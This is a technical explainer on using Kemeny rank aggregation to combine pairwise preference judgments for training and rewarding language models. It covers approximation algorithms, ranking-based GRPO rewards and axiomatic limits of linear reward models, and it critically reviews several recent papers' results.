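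Other exact methods use agreement between annotators directly. *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores* (2010), a student thesis from the University of Jena, describes algorithms whose running time is exponential only in a quantity such as the largest distance between two input rankings. If that distance is small, the algorithms are practical even with many options.

### Approximate rankings

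When an exact solution takes too long to compute, an approximation algorithm can find a ranking that is close to optimal. An algorithm with an approximation factor of 2, for example, always returns a ranking with at most twice the minimum disagreement.

A guarantee about disagreement is more demanding than one about agreement. Every judgment agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse, so the better of the two agrees with at least half the judgments. Choosing it guarantees at least half the maximum agreement, even if the program starts from alphabetical order. Suppose there are 224 judgments and the Kemeny ranking agrees with 214 and disagrees with 10. A guarantee of half the maximum agreement requires only 107 agreements and so allows 117 disagreements, while a guarantee within a factor of 2 of the minimum disagreement allows at most 20.

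Guarantees that limit a ranking's disagreement to a multiple of the minimum become weak when judges disagree a lot. In the nine-vote example, the minimum is 10, so a factor of 2 allows a disagreement of up to 20. The worst ranking has a disagreement of 17, so every ranking meets the guarantee.

Ailon, Charikar and Newman proposed pivot sorting, which works like the sorting algorithm quicksort. It picks a random response as the pivot, places the responses that beat it above and the others below, and repeats this within each part. In the nine-vote example, pivoting on A gives C > A > B, pivoting on B gives A > B > C, and pivoting on C gives B > C > A. The average disagreement is 12, compared with a minimum of 10.

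Pivot sorting orders two responses against the majority preference only when they form a cycle with the pivot. With one judgment per pair, every ranking must disagree with at least one of the three judgments in a cycle, and the proof uses this to show that the expected disagreement is at most three times the minimum. With several judgments per pair, the factor rises to 5, because going against a bare majority adds much less to the disagreement of an optimal ranking than going against a unanimous one.

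Sorting by Borda score also has a factor of 5. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra prove this for tables in which the two weights for each pair add up to 1. Vote shares always do, and counts are equivalent to shares if every pair has the same number of judgments. They also construct tournaments in which the Borda ranking's disagreement comes as close as you like to five times the minimum, so the factor cannot be improved for this method. Typical results can be much better. In the eleven-vote example, Borda's ranking has a disagreement of 30 or 35, depending on how the program breaks a tie, compared with a minimum of 25.

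Phung and Hamel (2026), in *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem*, prove an approximation factor of 9 for sorting by Copeland score under the same condition on the weights, and a factor of 4 when the votes come from complete rankings. They report that Copeland tends to produce better rankings than Borda in practice, despite its weaker guarantee.

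If the annotators submit complete rankings, a program can also minimize the footrule distance, which adds up how many places each response moves between two rankings. This distance is always between one and two times the Kendall tau distance. The ranking with the smallest total footrule distance therefore has at most twice the minimum disagreement.

The methods have these approximation factors:

| Method | Complete rankings | Separate judgments, the same number for each pair |
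|---|---|---|
| Pivot sorting, on average | 2 | 5, or 3 with one judgment per pair |
| Borda score | 5 | 5 |
| Copeland score | 4 | 9 |
| Smallest footrule distance | 2 | not applicable |
| Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's scheme | 1 + ε | 1 + ε |

Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy give a polynomial-time approximation scheme in *How to Rank with Few Errors*. For any ε greater than zero, the algorithm finds a ranking whose disagreement is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. For a fixed ε, the running time grows as a power of the number of options, but it rises extremely fast as ε shrinks. The result is important in theory because it shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum, even though finding the optimum is NP-hard.

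None of the guarantees for separate judgments covers a table with missing pairs, because they require the two weights for each pair to add up to 1. If nobody has compared a pair, both of its weights are zero.

### The judgments cost more than the ranking

Developers usually sample between 4 and 16 responses per prompt, few enough that finding the exact Kemeny ranking takes negligible time. Collecting the votes takes much more computation. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so querying a generative reward model eight times per pair takes 224 language model calls, each of which may generate a paragraph of analysis before the vote. Dynamic programming then ranks the responses in 1,024 steps of simple arithmetic. With 16 responses, the totals are 960 calls and about half a million steps, which is still far less computation than generating the text.

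Wang and colleagues nevertheless use a greedy heuristic that Davenport and Kalagnanam published in 2004. It works like ranked pairs, so on the eleven-vote example it would put X first instead of Y. Saving computation does not justify this error for groups of eight responses.

Reducing the number of judgments would save more. Wang and colleagues say that ranking m responses against one another takes a number of queries proportional to m log m, the usual figure for sorting. A sorting algorithm can order eight items with at most 17 comparisons instead of all 28. But it skips comparisons by inferring that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so it may never make the comparison that would reveal a cycle. The Kemeny rule can only weigh contradictions that appear in the judgments, and finding all of them requires comparing all m(m − 1)/2 pairs.

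Responses are ranked only against others to the same prompt, so a dataset with many prompts needs many small Kemeny rankings. Ranking eight responses for each of 10,000 prompts takes about 10.2 million steps, slightly fewer than a single ranking of 20 responses.

Dynamic programming is infeasible for ranking thousands of items together, and an integer program is practical only if most pairs are easy to settle in advance. Even storing the table of comparisons can be difficult, since 100,000 items form about 5 billion pairs. *An Efficient Semi-Streaming PTAS for Tournament Feedback Arc Set with Few Passes* (Baweja, Jia and Woodruff, 2021) gives an approximation scheme that reads the comparisons in sequence a few times instead of holding them all in memory. The scheme still assumes that every pair has a comparison, and few developers could afford to collect 5 billion of them.

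## Using a Kemeny ranking as a training signal

A Kemeny ranking orders a few responses to one prompt, but training needs labels, a loss or a reward. A developer can use the ranking to correct contradictory labels before training a reward model, train on the whole ranking as a single example, or convert each response's position into a reward during reinforcement learning. The experiments closest to the Kemeny rule concern reinforcement learning.

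### Correcting labels before training

In the nine-vote example (A over B by 7 to 2, B over C by 6 to 3, C over A by 5 to 4), the Kemeny ranking A, B, C contradicts only the majority for C over A. A developer who wants one label per pair can flip the majority label for that pair or drop the pair. Either choice removes the cycle, so by the theorem of Liu, Long and colleagues some reward model can match all the resulting labels.

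A model trained on the corrected data can be overconfident. If the developer drops the A–C pair and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes on the other two pairs, the scores are 1.95 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. The model then predicts that 88 percent of judges would prefer A to C, although five of the nine preferred C. Flipping the label instead turns a narrow vote for C into a label for A that looks the same as a unanimous one. A gentler correction would replace the 5–4 vote with an even split. B would then have half a vote more than C in total, so the fitted scores would rank A first, then B, with C close behind B.

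Several projects clean up contradictory labels using rules other than Kemeny's. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) keeps a pair if its label agrees with a trusted reward model and also with either a second reward model or a group of language model judges, and it flips some of the other labels. It estimates that about a quarter of its pairs come from subjective, contentious tasks, and that cycles and conflicting labels are concentrated in those tasks. Corrections are therefore most common on questions where annotators may want different things.

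In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, different human annotators compare five responses to a prompt, three at a time, in five overlapping tasks. A program then merges the responses in each cycle into one tied group and ranks the groups. The project uses these partial rankings to test reward models, not to train them. Merging never has to overrule a majority, but it can discard a lot of information. In the eleven-vote example, every response belongs to a cycle, so all four would tie, even though X beat Y by 10 to 1.

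### Removing cycles from several judges' votes

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, come closer to the Kemeny rule. Their method, GED, has several language models judge every pair of responses and adds up their votes in one weighted graph. Like the Kemeny rule, it then looks for a minimum feedback arc set, but it uses a fast heuristic that may not find the best solution.

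Cycles were common in their data. When GPT-4o compared ten answers to each problem, 64 percent of its graphs for HumanEval, a programming test, contained a cycle, as did 38 percent for MATH, a mathematics test. These rates are not comparable with the 5 to 8 percent that other judges produced with four answers, because ten answers form 120 groups of three that could contain a cycle, while four answers form only 4.

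In the main test, a larger model, Qwen2-72B, wrote ten answers to each question and the judges chose one. The table gives the average score of the chosen answers on five benchmarks:

| Judge | Cycles left in | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.04 | 53.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.73 | 53.61 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.25 | 53.54 |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.07 | 55.02 |
| The three smaller models together | 54.87 | 56.05 |

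Removing cycles improved results with every judge, by 0.9 to 2.0 points. The figures are averages of three runs, without error bars. The largest gain was with Qwen2-72B as the judge, and about four fifths of it came from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. After cycle removal, 13 more of those problems had a correct answer.

Hu and colleagues also used GED to choose training data. They generated eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts, kept the one GED ranked highest, and fine-tuned two small language models on the results. A separate reward model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers. Llama-2-7B averaged 67.2 when trained on GED's choices and 66.7 when trained on the longest response to each prompt. Mistral-7B averaged 63.0 and 62.5, although the paper prints the first figure as 63.5, which does not match the four scores behind it. These half-point gains may come from using three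 judges rather than from removing cycles, because the test did not include GED without cycle removal. Hu and colleagues also did not train a reward model in this test.

One of the comparison methods, *ContraSolver* (2024), has a language model judge its own responses. ContraSolver starts from the heaviest set of arrows that connects the responses without a loop, then adds other arrows that don't contradict the order. It uses the selected pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model.

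None of these projects trained a reward model on labels that a Kemeny ranking had corrected, so the effect of doing so is unknown.

### Training on the whole ranking

A listwise loss takes a complete ranking as one training example. The standard choice is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. For three responses with scores r,

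P(A, B, C) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)) × e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C)).

If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the probability is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, which is 0.72. With two responses, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, argue that splitting a ranking into pairs wastes information, because a pairwise loss treats related pairs from the same ranking as separate. Tang and Feng similarly criticize InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model whose developers collected rankings and converted them into all possible pairs.

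The argument applies to a single annotator's ranking, but a Kemeny ranking summarizes many separate judgments and contains less information than the votes. For example, the nine-vote table gives the same ranking as unanimous votes for A over B, B over C and A over C, so both produce the same listwise loss. A developer who has the votes should have a good reason for discarding them.

The existing listwise experiments don't test the Kemeny rule either. Haldar and colleagues had five language models answer each prompt and sorted the answers by their scores from a discriminative reward model. Scores can't form a cycle, so the Kemeny rule would have produced the same ranking. They also kept only rankings whose neighboring scores were well separated. Their loss gives more weight to comparisons between answers that are far apart in the ranking, and they report that its two best versions beat a Plackett-Luce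 version of DPO. Their method and Tang and Feng's both train the language model directly.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a reward model on whole rankings. Their generative reward model takes a written principle, such as a preference for concise answers, and a group of responses, and returns scores and a ranking. They train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching a consensus of language model judges. To build the consensus rankings for their benchmark, they look for the longest list of responses, taken from one judge's ranking, in which enough judges (three of four, for example) support the order of every pair. This leaves out the responses on which the judges disagree, whereas the Kemeny rule ranks every response.

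### Turning positions into rewards

The most direct test of the Kemeny idea in reinforcement learning is in the August 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues. They found that their generative reward model lost most of its advantage over the discriminative one when they used it to supply rewards. The usual reward is the probability the model assigns to the label of the winning response. When the model writes an analysis first, the analysis usually determines the verdict, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 and barely distinguishes a good response from a slightly better one. In a related test with a model that labeled responses one at a time, 88 percent of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

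Their method, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), uses only the verdicts:

1. Train a generative reward model on the 40,500 human-labeled comparisons in the HelpSteer3 dataset, including the annotators' written reasons.
2. Sample eight responses to a prompt from the language model in training.
3. Have the reward model compare all 28 pairs, up to eight times each, with the two responses in random order.
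4. Go through the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest, fixing the order of each pair unless it would close a cycle.
5. Give each response a reward of 0.1 for every response ranked below it.
6. Update the language model with GRPO.

Wang and colleagues call step 4 "conflict-aware ranking adjustment" and justify it with the Kemeny rule. In the basic version, which has one verdict per pair and no adjustment, a response receives a reward of 0.1 for each comparison it wins, so its total reward is 0.1 times its Copeland score.

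A variant compares each sampled response with eight fixed "anchor" responses from a reference model. The reward is 0.1 for each anchor the response beats. This variant never compares the sampled responses with each other, so it has no cycles to resolve and no Kemeny step.

The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter (8B) reward model training LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before it answers:

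| Source of reward | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Generative, label probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Comparisons among responses, one vote | 38.7 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| The same with eight votes and the adjustment | 40.0 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Comparisons with anchors, one vote | 39.4 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
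| The same with eight votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

AlpacaEval2 and WildBench test open-ended chat, and the other two test knowledge and mathematics. The paper's headline gain on AlpacaEval2, from 35.8 to 41.3, comes from the anchor variant, so it is not evidence for the Kemeny rule.

Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain from using comparisons. With the smaller, 3B reward model, Wang and colleagues gave the label-probability method as many queries as the comparison method. The label-probability method scored 32.8 on AlpacaEval2 with majority voting and 30.1 with averaged probabilities, while comparing responses without any adjustment scored 36.4.

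### How much the adjustment adds

An ablation, a test that removes one component, isolates the effect of the adjustment:

| Gain from the adjustment | 3B reward model | 8B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval2 | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| MMLU-Redux | +1.3 | +1.5 |

All four differences are positive, but Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. If each of AlpacaEval2's 805 prompts were scored as a simple win or loss, a score near 40 percent would have a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of prompts alone. Retraining with a different random seed would add variation.

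The AlpacaEval2 gain for the 8B model also looks odd compared with the main results. Without the 1.9 points from the adjustment, the version with eight votes would score 38.1, less than the 38.7 the model scored with one vote. Either extra votes hurt unless a developer also removes cycles, or differences of this size are partly noise.

The main tables also help separate the effect of extra votes from that of the adjustment. They cover six training setups and five benchmarks, so each method has 30 scores with one vote and 30 with eight. When responses were compared with each other, moving to eight votes and adding the adjustment raised 28 of the 30 scores, by 1.2 points on average. When responses were compared with anchors, moving to eight votes without the adjustment also raised 28 of the 30, by the same average. This evidence is limited because each method's scores come from only six pairs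 of training runs, and voting may not help both methods equally. Still, the similar gains suggest that most of the improvement comes from the extra votes.

The choice of checkpoint may also favor AlpacaEval2. The researchers saved the language model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that scored best on 500 validation prompts under AlpacaEval2's scoring method.

### Ranked pairs in place of Kemeny

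The algorithm printed in the paper is essentially ranked pairs, so it can give the highest reward to a response that the exact Kemeny ranking puts last, such as X in the eleven-vote example. The paper's proof covers only the exact ranking, so it doesn't apply to the algorithm that produced the results.

With one vote per pair, every margin is 1, and the order in which the program visits the pairs determines how the program breaks a cycle. Eight votes per pair help, but a reward model equally likely to choose either of two responses would still produce a 4–4 tie 27 percent of the time. The algorithm appears to settle ties in favor of the lower-numbered response, which adds noise because the numbering is unrelated to quality.

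Wang and colleagues give the number of comparisons as m log m for m responses, which understates how fast it grows. With base-2 logarithms, the formula gives 24 comparisons for eight responses, close to the actual 28. For 64 responses it gives 384, while the actual number is 2,016.

Anchors save comparisons only if there are few of them. Eight responses and eight anchors need 64 comparisons, more than twice the 28 needed to compare the responses with each other. Yet the anchor variant trained faster:

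| Source of reward | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|
| Discriminative reward model | 8.2 |
| Generative, label probability | 10.5 |
| Comparisons among responses, one vote | 13.2 |
| The same with eight votes and the adjustment | 15.2 |
| Comparisons with anchors, one vote | 10.6 |
| The same with eight votes | 11.8 |

Going from 28 queries per prompt to 224 added only two hours, which is surprisingly little for eight times as many queries. The researchers ran eight copies of the reward model in parallel and overlapped their work with language model training, which may have hidden some of the extra time. The difference would probably be larger for developers with less hardware.

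### A similar experiment with repeated runs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested a related method, training each model five times. Their judge, Qwen3-32B, gives one verdict per pair and may declare a tie. A heuristic then builds an approximate Kemeny ranking by placing unbeaten responses at the top and responses with no wins at the bottom. When there are neither, it next places the response with the most wins minus losses. Verdicts that contradict the finished ranking are deleted, and each response's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

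The table compares this reward with the plain win rate for Qwen3-14B, with standard deviations over the five runs:

| Benchmark | Win rate | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 52.9 ± 1.1 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 7.58 ± 0.11 | 8.06 ± 0.10 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 7.10 ± 0.19 | 7.54 ± 0.34 |
| WritingBench | 8.44 ± 0.04 | 8.56 ± 0.05 |

The gain on Arena-Hard is 1.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 2.8. The gains on WritingBench and the first turn of MT-Bench are much larger than the variation between runs. Cycle removal also scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on Arena-Hard under all four sets of judge instructions tested. With a smaller model and a different training algorithm, the gain on the first turn of MT-Bench was again clear, but the WritingBench scores were almost equal, at 8.37 and 8.39.

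This is better evidence than a single run, but the size of the MT-Bench gain is puzzling. If a prompt has no cycle, the heuristic deletes nothing, and wins minus losses gives the same training signal as the win rate, provided a tie counts as half a win. The whole gain must therefore come from prompts with cycles, unless the two methods treated ties differently. This judge produced a cycle for only about 7 percent of prompts with four responses, although larger groups would have more.

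The experiment also doesn't show that the Kemeny rule works better than HodgeRank, which finds the scores whose differences best fit the pairwise results by least squares. HodgeRank reached 52.5 ± 1.0 on Arena-Hard, too close to the Kemeny rule's 52.9 to tell the two apart.

### What positions leave out

A strict ranking of eight responses always produces the rewards 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7. Their mean is 0.35 and their standard deviation is about 0.229. After GRPO's normalization, the top response always has a reward, called its advantage, of

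(0.7 − 0.35) / 0.229 = 1.53.

The next three have 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22, and the bottom four have the same values with a minus sign. These values are the same whether every vote was 8 to 0 or 5 to 3. If the eight responses are equally good and the judge votes at random, training still pushes the language model toward one of them as strongly as if the votes had been unanimous.

Wang and colleagues say that a good reward should reflect how much better one response is than another, and they argue that counting wins achieves this because a much better response beats more competitors. But when the majority preferences contain no ties or cycles, the win counts for eight responses are always 0 to 7, however large or small the differences in quality.

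Suppose one response beats each of the other seven by 8 to 0, and those seven tie 4 to 4 with each other. Rewards based on vote totals give the best response an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38. A strict ranking gives the best response only 1.53. It also gives one of the seven equal responses 1.09 and another −1.53, only because of how the program breaks ties.

The nine-vote example shows how the reward rules treat a cycle. After normalization, the advantages are:

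| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of majorities won | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position in the Kemeny ranking | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Total votes | 1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Each response wins one majority, so counting wins gives no signal among the three. (The printed algorithm would still separate them, because it sorts by wins, breaks ties arbitrarily, and then assigns rewards by position.) The Kemeny ranking restores a signal, which is useful if the cycle is due to noise. But the signal is fragile, because changing one vote can make A, B, C tie with C, A, B, which could move C's advantage from −1.22 to 1.22.

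Changing the reward of 0.1 per position does not help, because GRPO's normalization cancels any common factor. Wang and colleagues found that performance fell when this factor rose above 1, which they attribute to amplified noise and unstable normalization. A more likely cause is the extra reward of 1 for correct formatting, which they add when the language model reasons before answering. At 0.1 per position, this extra reward means a badly formatted response can never outscore a well-formatted one, but formatting hardly matters at 10 per position.

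A reward based only on positions also doesn't show whether the language model is improving, because the average is 0.35 for every group. With fixed anchors, the average can rise as the responses get better.

### Keeping the margins

The simplest way to keep margins is to use vote totals or Bradley-Terry scores as rewards, but this gives up the Kemeny order. A developer who wants both could fit Bradley-Terry scores constrained so that they never reverse the Kemeny order. When the two methods rank a pair differently, the constrained fit would usually give both responses the same score.

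Another option is to set the reward gap between neighboring responses to the margin of the vote between them. A Kemeny ranking never contradicts the majority on two neighbors, so these gaps can't be negative, and a tied vote gives a gap of zero. In the nine-vote example, the margins of 5 for A over B and 3 for B over C would produce rewards of 8, 3 and 0 for A, B and C. This method ignores the votes between responses that are not neighbors, including the five votes for C over A.

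A developer who can estimate the judge's accuracy could average over all possible rankings instead of using only one. Each response's reward would be the average number of responses ranked below it, with each ranking weighted by its probability. If each judgment in the nine-vote example is right with probability 0.6, the rewards are 1.49 for A, 0.81 for B and 0.70 for C. B and C get similar rewards because the evidence for their order is weak. This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent.

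Yu and colleagues instead keep margins in the reward used to train the reward model itself. If the reference scores are 5 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, this reward penalizes swapping A and B more than swapping B and C. Their method requires reference scores as well as a ranking.

GRPO still removes the overall scale of all these rewards because it divides by the standard deviation within each group. A group of nearly equal responses therefore gets advantages as large as those of a group with obvious differences, and margins can affect only the spacing within a group. To keep the scale, the developer would have to omit the division or skip prompts on which the votes are close to even.

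## Training a reward model on the Kemeny objective itself

A Kemeny ranking can't serve as a reward model because it doesn't cover responses that nobody has judged. But a developer can apply the Kemeny objective to a model by looking for the parameters whose ranking contradicts the fewest training judgments. The form of the model then limits which rankings are possible.

### Which rankings a model can produce

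Ge and colleagues study linear reward models. Each response has a fixed list of numbers, its features x₁ to x_d, and the model has one weight for each feature. The score is the weighted sum

r(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

This describes a language model reward model exactly if the developer trains only the final layer. A ranking is *feasible* if some choice of weights produces it without ties.

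*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with one feature whose value is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. A positive weight gives the ranking C, B, A and a negative weight gives A, B, C. No weight puts B first, even if every annotator ranks B first.

More features make more rankings feasible. With two features and six responses, at most 30 of the 720 rankings are feasible. With d features and at most d + 1 responses, every ranking is feasible if the responses' feature vectors are affinely independent. A model with hundreds of features can therefore probably produce any ranking of eight responses to one prompt. The limit on feasible rankings matters when the same weights have to order the responses to thousands of prompts.

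### The linear Kemeny rule

Ge and colleagues define the linear Kemeny rule as the choice of weights that minimizes

the sum over all i and j of w_ij × 1[r(j) > r(i)],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This is the disagreement of the ranking that the scores produce. The scores must not tie, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would contradict no judgments at all. The rule therefore returns the feasible ranking with the least disagreement. One way to find it is to go through every ranking and check whether it is feasible, which takes exponential time.

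### Why convex losses fail

Developers normally minimize a convex loss such as Bradley-Terry's. Ge and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 is about Pareto optimality (following every unanimous preference) and pairwise majority consistency, both of which the Kemeny rule satisfies when every ranking is available. In a linear model, pairwise majority consistency applies only if the model can produce the ranking that matches every majority.

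Let ℓ(x) be the loss on one judgment, where x is the rejected response's score minus the preferred one's. The theorem covers every loss that is below ℓ(0), its value at a tie, for some x and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing. A linear model that minimizes any such loss can violate both conditions, even when annotators have ranked every response.

The proof uses six responses, in three pairs of near-copies. It leaves some numbers open, and the following choice is enough for Bradley-Terry:

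| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | 1.51 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 | 1.44 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0.72 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.07 |

Three annotators rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c, and a fourth ranks them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. All four prefer c′ to c, but the fitted model scores c higher. This violates Pareto optimality. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the first ranking matches every majority and is feasible with weights of 0.5 and 2. (The published proof gives weights of 1 and 1 for this ranking, which would put c above c′. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the error can be corrected.)

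The model fails because the loss depends on the size of the score gaps. To put c′ above c, the second weight must be more than twice the first. The gap between a and b is the first weight, and the gap between b and c is the sum of both weights, so the gap between b and c would be more than three times as large. But the annotators split 3 to 1 on both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lower when the two gaps are similar. It is lowest with weights of about 0.71 and 0.08. Reversing c and c′ adds little to the loss in comparison, because their scores are almost equal.

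The proof shows that the same thing happens for other losses if the share of annotators in each group is first chosen to suit the loss and the near-copies are then moved close enough to the originals.

### Why counting disagreements escapes the theorem

The Kemeny penalty for each judgment, the 0–1 loss, is a step function, so it isn't convex and Theorem 3.1 doesn't apply. Uneven gaps add no penalty as long as the order is right. In the six-response example, the majority ranking contradicts 14 judgments, all from the fourth annotator, while the Bradley-Terry order contradicts 18. The linear Kemeny rule returns the majority ranking.

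Ge and colleagues prove that the linear Kemeny rule satisfies pairwise majority consistency. Like the ordinary Kemeny rule, it also satisfies separability, their name for reinforcement, because merging two groups doesn't change which rankings are feasible.

### How linear Kemeny can overrule everyone

The linear Kemeny rule can still violate Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues' example has 20 responses, seven features and six annotators. The responses form one pair, {1, 2}, and six groups of three, from {3, 4, 5} to {18, 19, 20}. The features are such that the order within each group depends on only two of the weights:

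- Response 1 is above 2 if θ₁ > θ₂.
- The order 3, 4, 5 requires θ₂ > θ₃, the order 6, 7, 8 requires θ₃ > θ₄, and so on up to θ₆ > θ₇.
- The order 18, 19, 20 requires θ₇ > θ₁.

The seven requirements form a cycle, so no weights can meet all of them, and at least one group must be in reverse order. Each of the six annotators reverses a different group of three, and all of them rank response 1 first and response 2 second.

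The ordinary Kemeny ranking, 1 through 20 in order, has 18 disagreements but isn't feasible. Reversing a group of three overrules three 5–1 majorities, which adds 3 × 4 = 12 disagreements. Reversing 1 and 2 overrules one 6–0 majority, which adds only 6. The linear Kemeny rule therefore puts 2 first, although every annotator put 1 first. This also violates majority consistency, which requires a response that most annotators rank first to come first.

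Swapping 1 and 2 back would reduce the disagreement under the ordinary Kemeny rule, but here the swap changes the weights, which forces another group into reverse order.

A developer could require the model to respect every unanimous preference and minimize disagreements subject to that. Ge and colleagues show that this version loses separability and still violates majority consistency. In their example, three more annotators join the six, and one of the three prefers 2 to 1. Separately, the six and the three can produce the same ranking, with 1 first. Together they favor 1 over 2 by 8 votes to 1, so the preference is no longer unanimous and the model doesn't have to respect it. Reversing that pair overrules a margin of 7, while reversing any group of three overrules a total margin of at least 9, so 2 comes first.

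### The Copeland-based alternative

One can also train on a single majority label for each pair. Ge and colleagues prove that this gives pairwise majority consistency for essentially any nondecreasing loss. If the majority ranking is feasible, scaling up the weights that produce it brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value, while any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, and the loss on that pair is at least as large as for a tie.

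However, no rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee Pareto optimality in a linear model. The proof uses a response c* that beats every other by a majority but can't be ranked first because of its features. Whichever response the rule places above c*, there is a set of annotators with the same majorities who unanimously prefer c* to that response. The rule produces the same ranking for these annotators, which violates Pareto optimality.

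Ge and colleagues' solution is *leximax Copeland subject to PO* (LCPO), which fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it tries the remaining responses from highest Copeland score to lowest. It picks the first one that can go there in a feasible ranking that keeps the positions already filled and agrees with every unanimous preference. In the 20-response example, LCPO ranks responses 1 to 17 in order, followed by 20, 19 and 18. This ranking has 30 disagreements, compared with 24 for the linear Kemeny ranking, but it contradicts no unanimous preference.

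LCPO satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and majority consistency. It also satisfies winner monotonicity, meaning that moving the winner up in an annotator's ranking can't make it lose. It violates separability, as Copeland's rule does.

Each check for a feasible ranking is a linear program, so ranking m responses requires solving up to m(m + 1)/2 linear programs. That is 36 for eight responses, and it would be about 3.3 billion for Wang and colleagues' 40,500 training pairs, which contain up to 81,000 different responses. LCPO also requires at least one feasible ranking that respects every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that each annotator's own ranking is feasible. Nasipuri and colleagues object that nobody can check this assumption without collecting complete rankings, and that LCPO returns nothing if no ranking meets this requirement.

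### Larger models and real preferences

A more flexible model makes more rankings feasible but does not necessarily remove the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that loss-based training can violate Pareto optimality when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with suitable limits on its parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. The paper also shows that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality on an idealized dataset whose comparisons have equal lengths and evenly cover all directions in feature space. According to Nasipuri and colleagues, pairwise majority consistency still fails on such a dataset.

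Nasipuri and colleagues also fit linear models to real rankings. In their dataset, five people ranked four AI-written statements on each of many questions. The researchers sampled 500 questions at a time and used 768 features from a fixed text-embedding model. Their integer program counts the majority preferences that the weights contradict, ignoring the size of each majority, so it is closer to Slater's rule than to Kemeny's. The program is slow to solve, so they replaced the count with a convex measure, the total amount by which score gaps fall short of a small target.

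| Share of preferences contradicted | Linear Bradley-Terry | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| All majorities | 17.5% | 1.4% |
| Unanimous votes only | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The percentages measure how well each model fits the comparisons used to train it. They don't show that the method ranks new statements better, and with 768 weights for 2,000 statements, overfitting is a real possibility.

### Smoothing the count

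Most reward models learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in whichever direction reduces the loss. The 0–1 loss gives it no direction to follow, because a small change in the scores usually leaves every pair in the same order. A smooth substitute is

loss = σ(−d / τ),

where d is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's and τ is a positive number called the temperature. As τ falls toward zero, the loss approaches 0 for any pair in the right order and 1 for any pair in the wrong order. The total therefore approaches the Kemeny disagreement.

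The slope of the loss determines how strongly a judgment pushes the two scores apart. It is σ(−d) for Bradley-Terry and σ(d/τ) × σ(−d/τ) / τ for the smoothed loss:

| Score gap d | Bradley-Terry | Smoothed, τ = 1 | Smoothed, τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | less than 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | less than 0.001 |

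The Bradley-Terry loss has its largest gradients on pairs that the model gets badly wrong, while the smoothed loss has almost no gradient on them. The small gradient limits the influence of a mistaken label, but if the label is right, training may never correct the model's error. Lowering the temperature makes the smoothed loss match the Kemeny objective more closely, but it also makes this problem worse.

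The smoothed loss is also not convex, so gradient descent can stop at the wrong ranking. In the eleven-vote example, the Kemeny ranking is Y, P, Q, X. If training starts with widely spaced scores in the order X, Y, P, Q, only pairs of neighboring responses contribute much to the gradient. In each of these pairs, a majority prefers the response that already scores higher, so training keeps the order.

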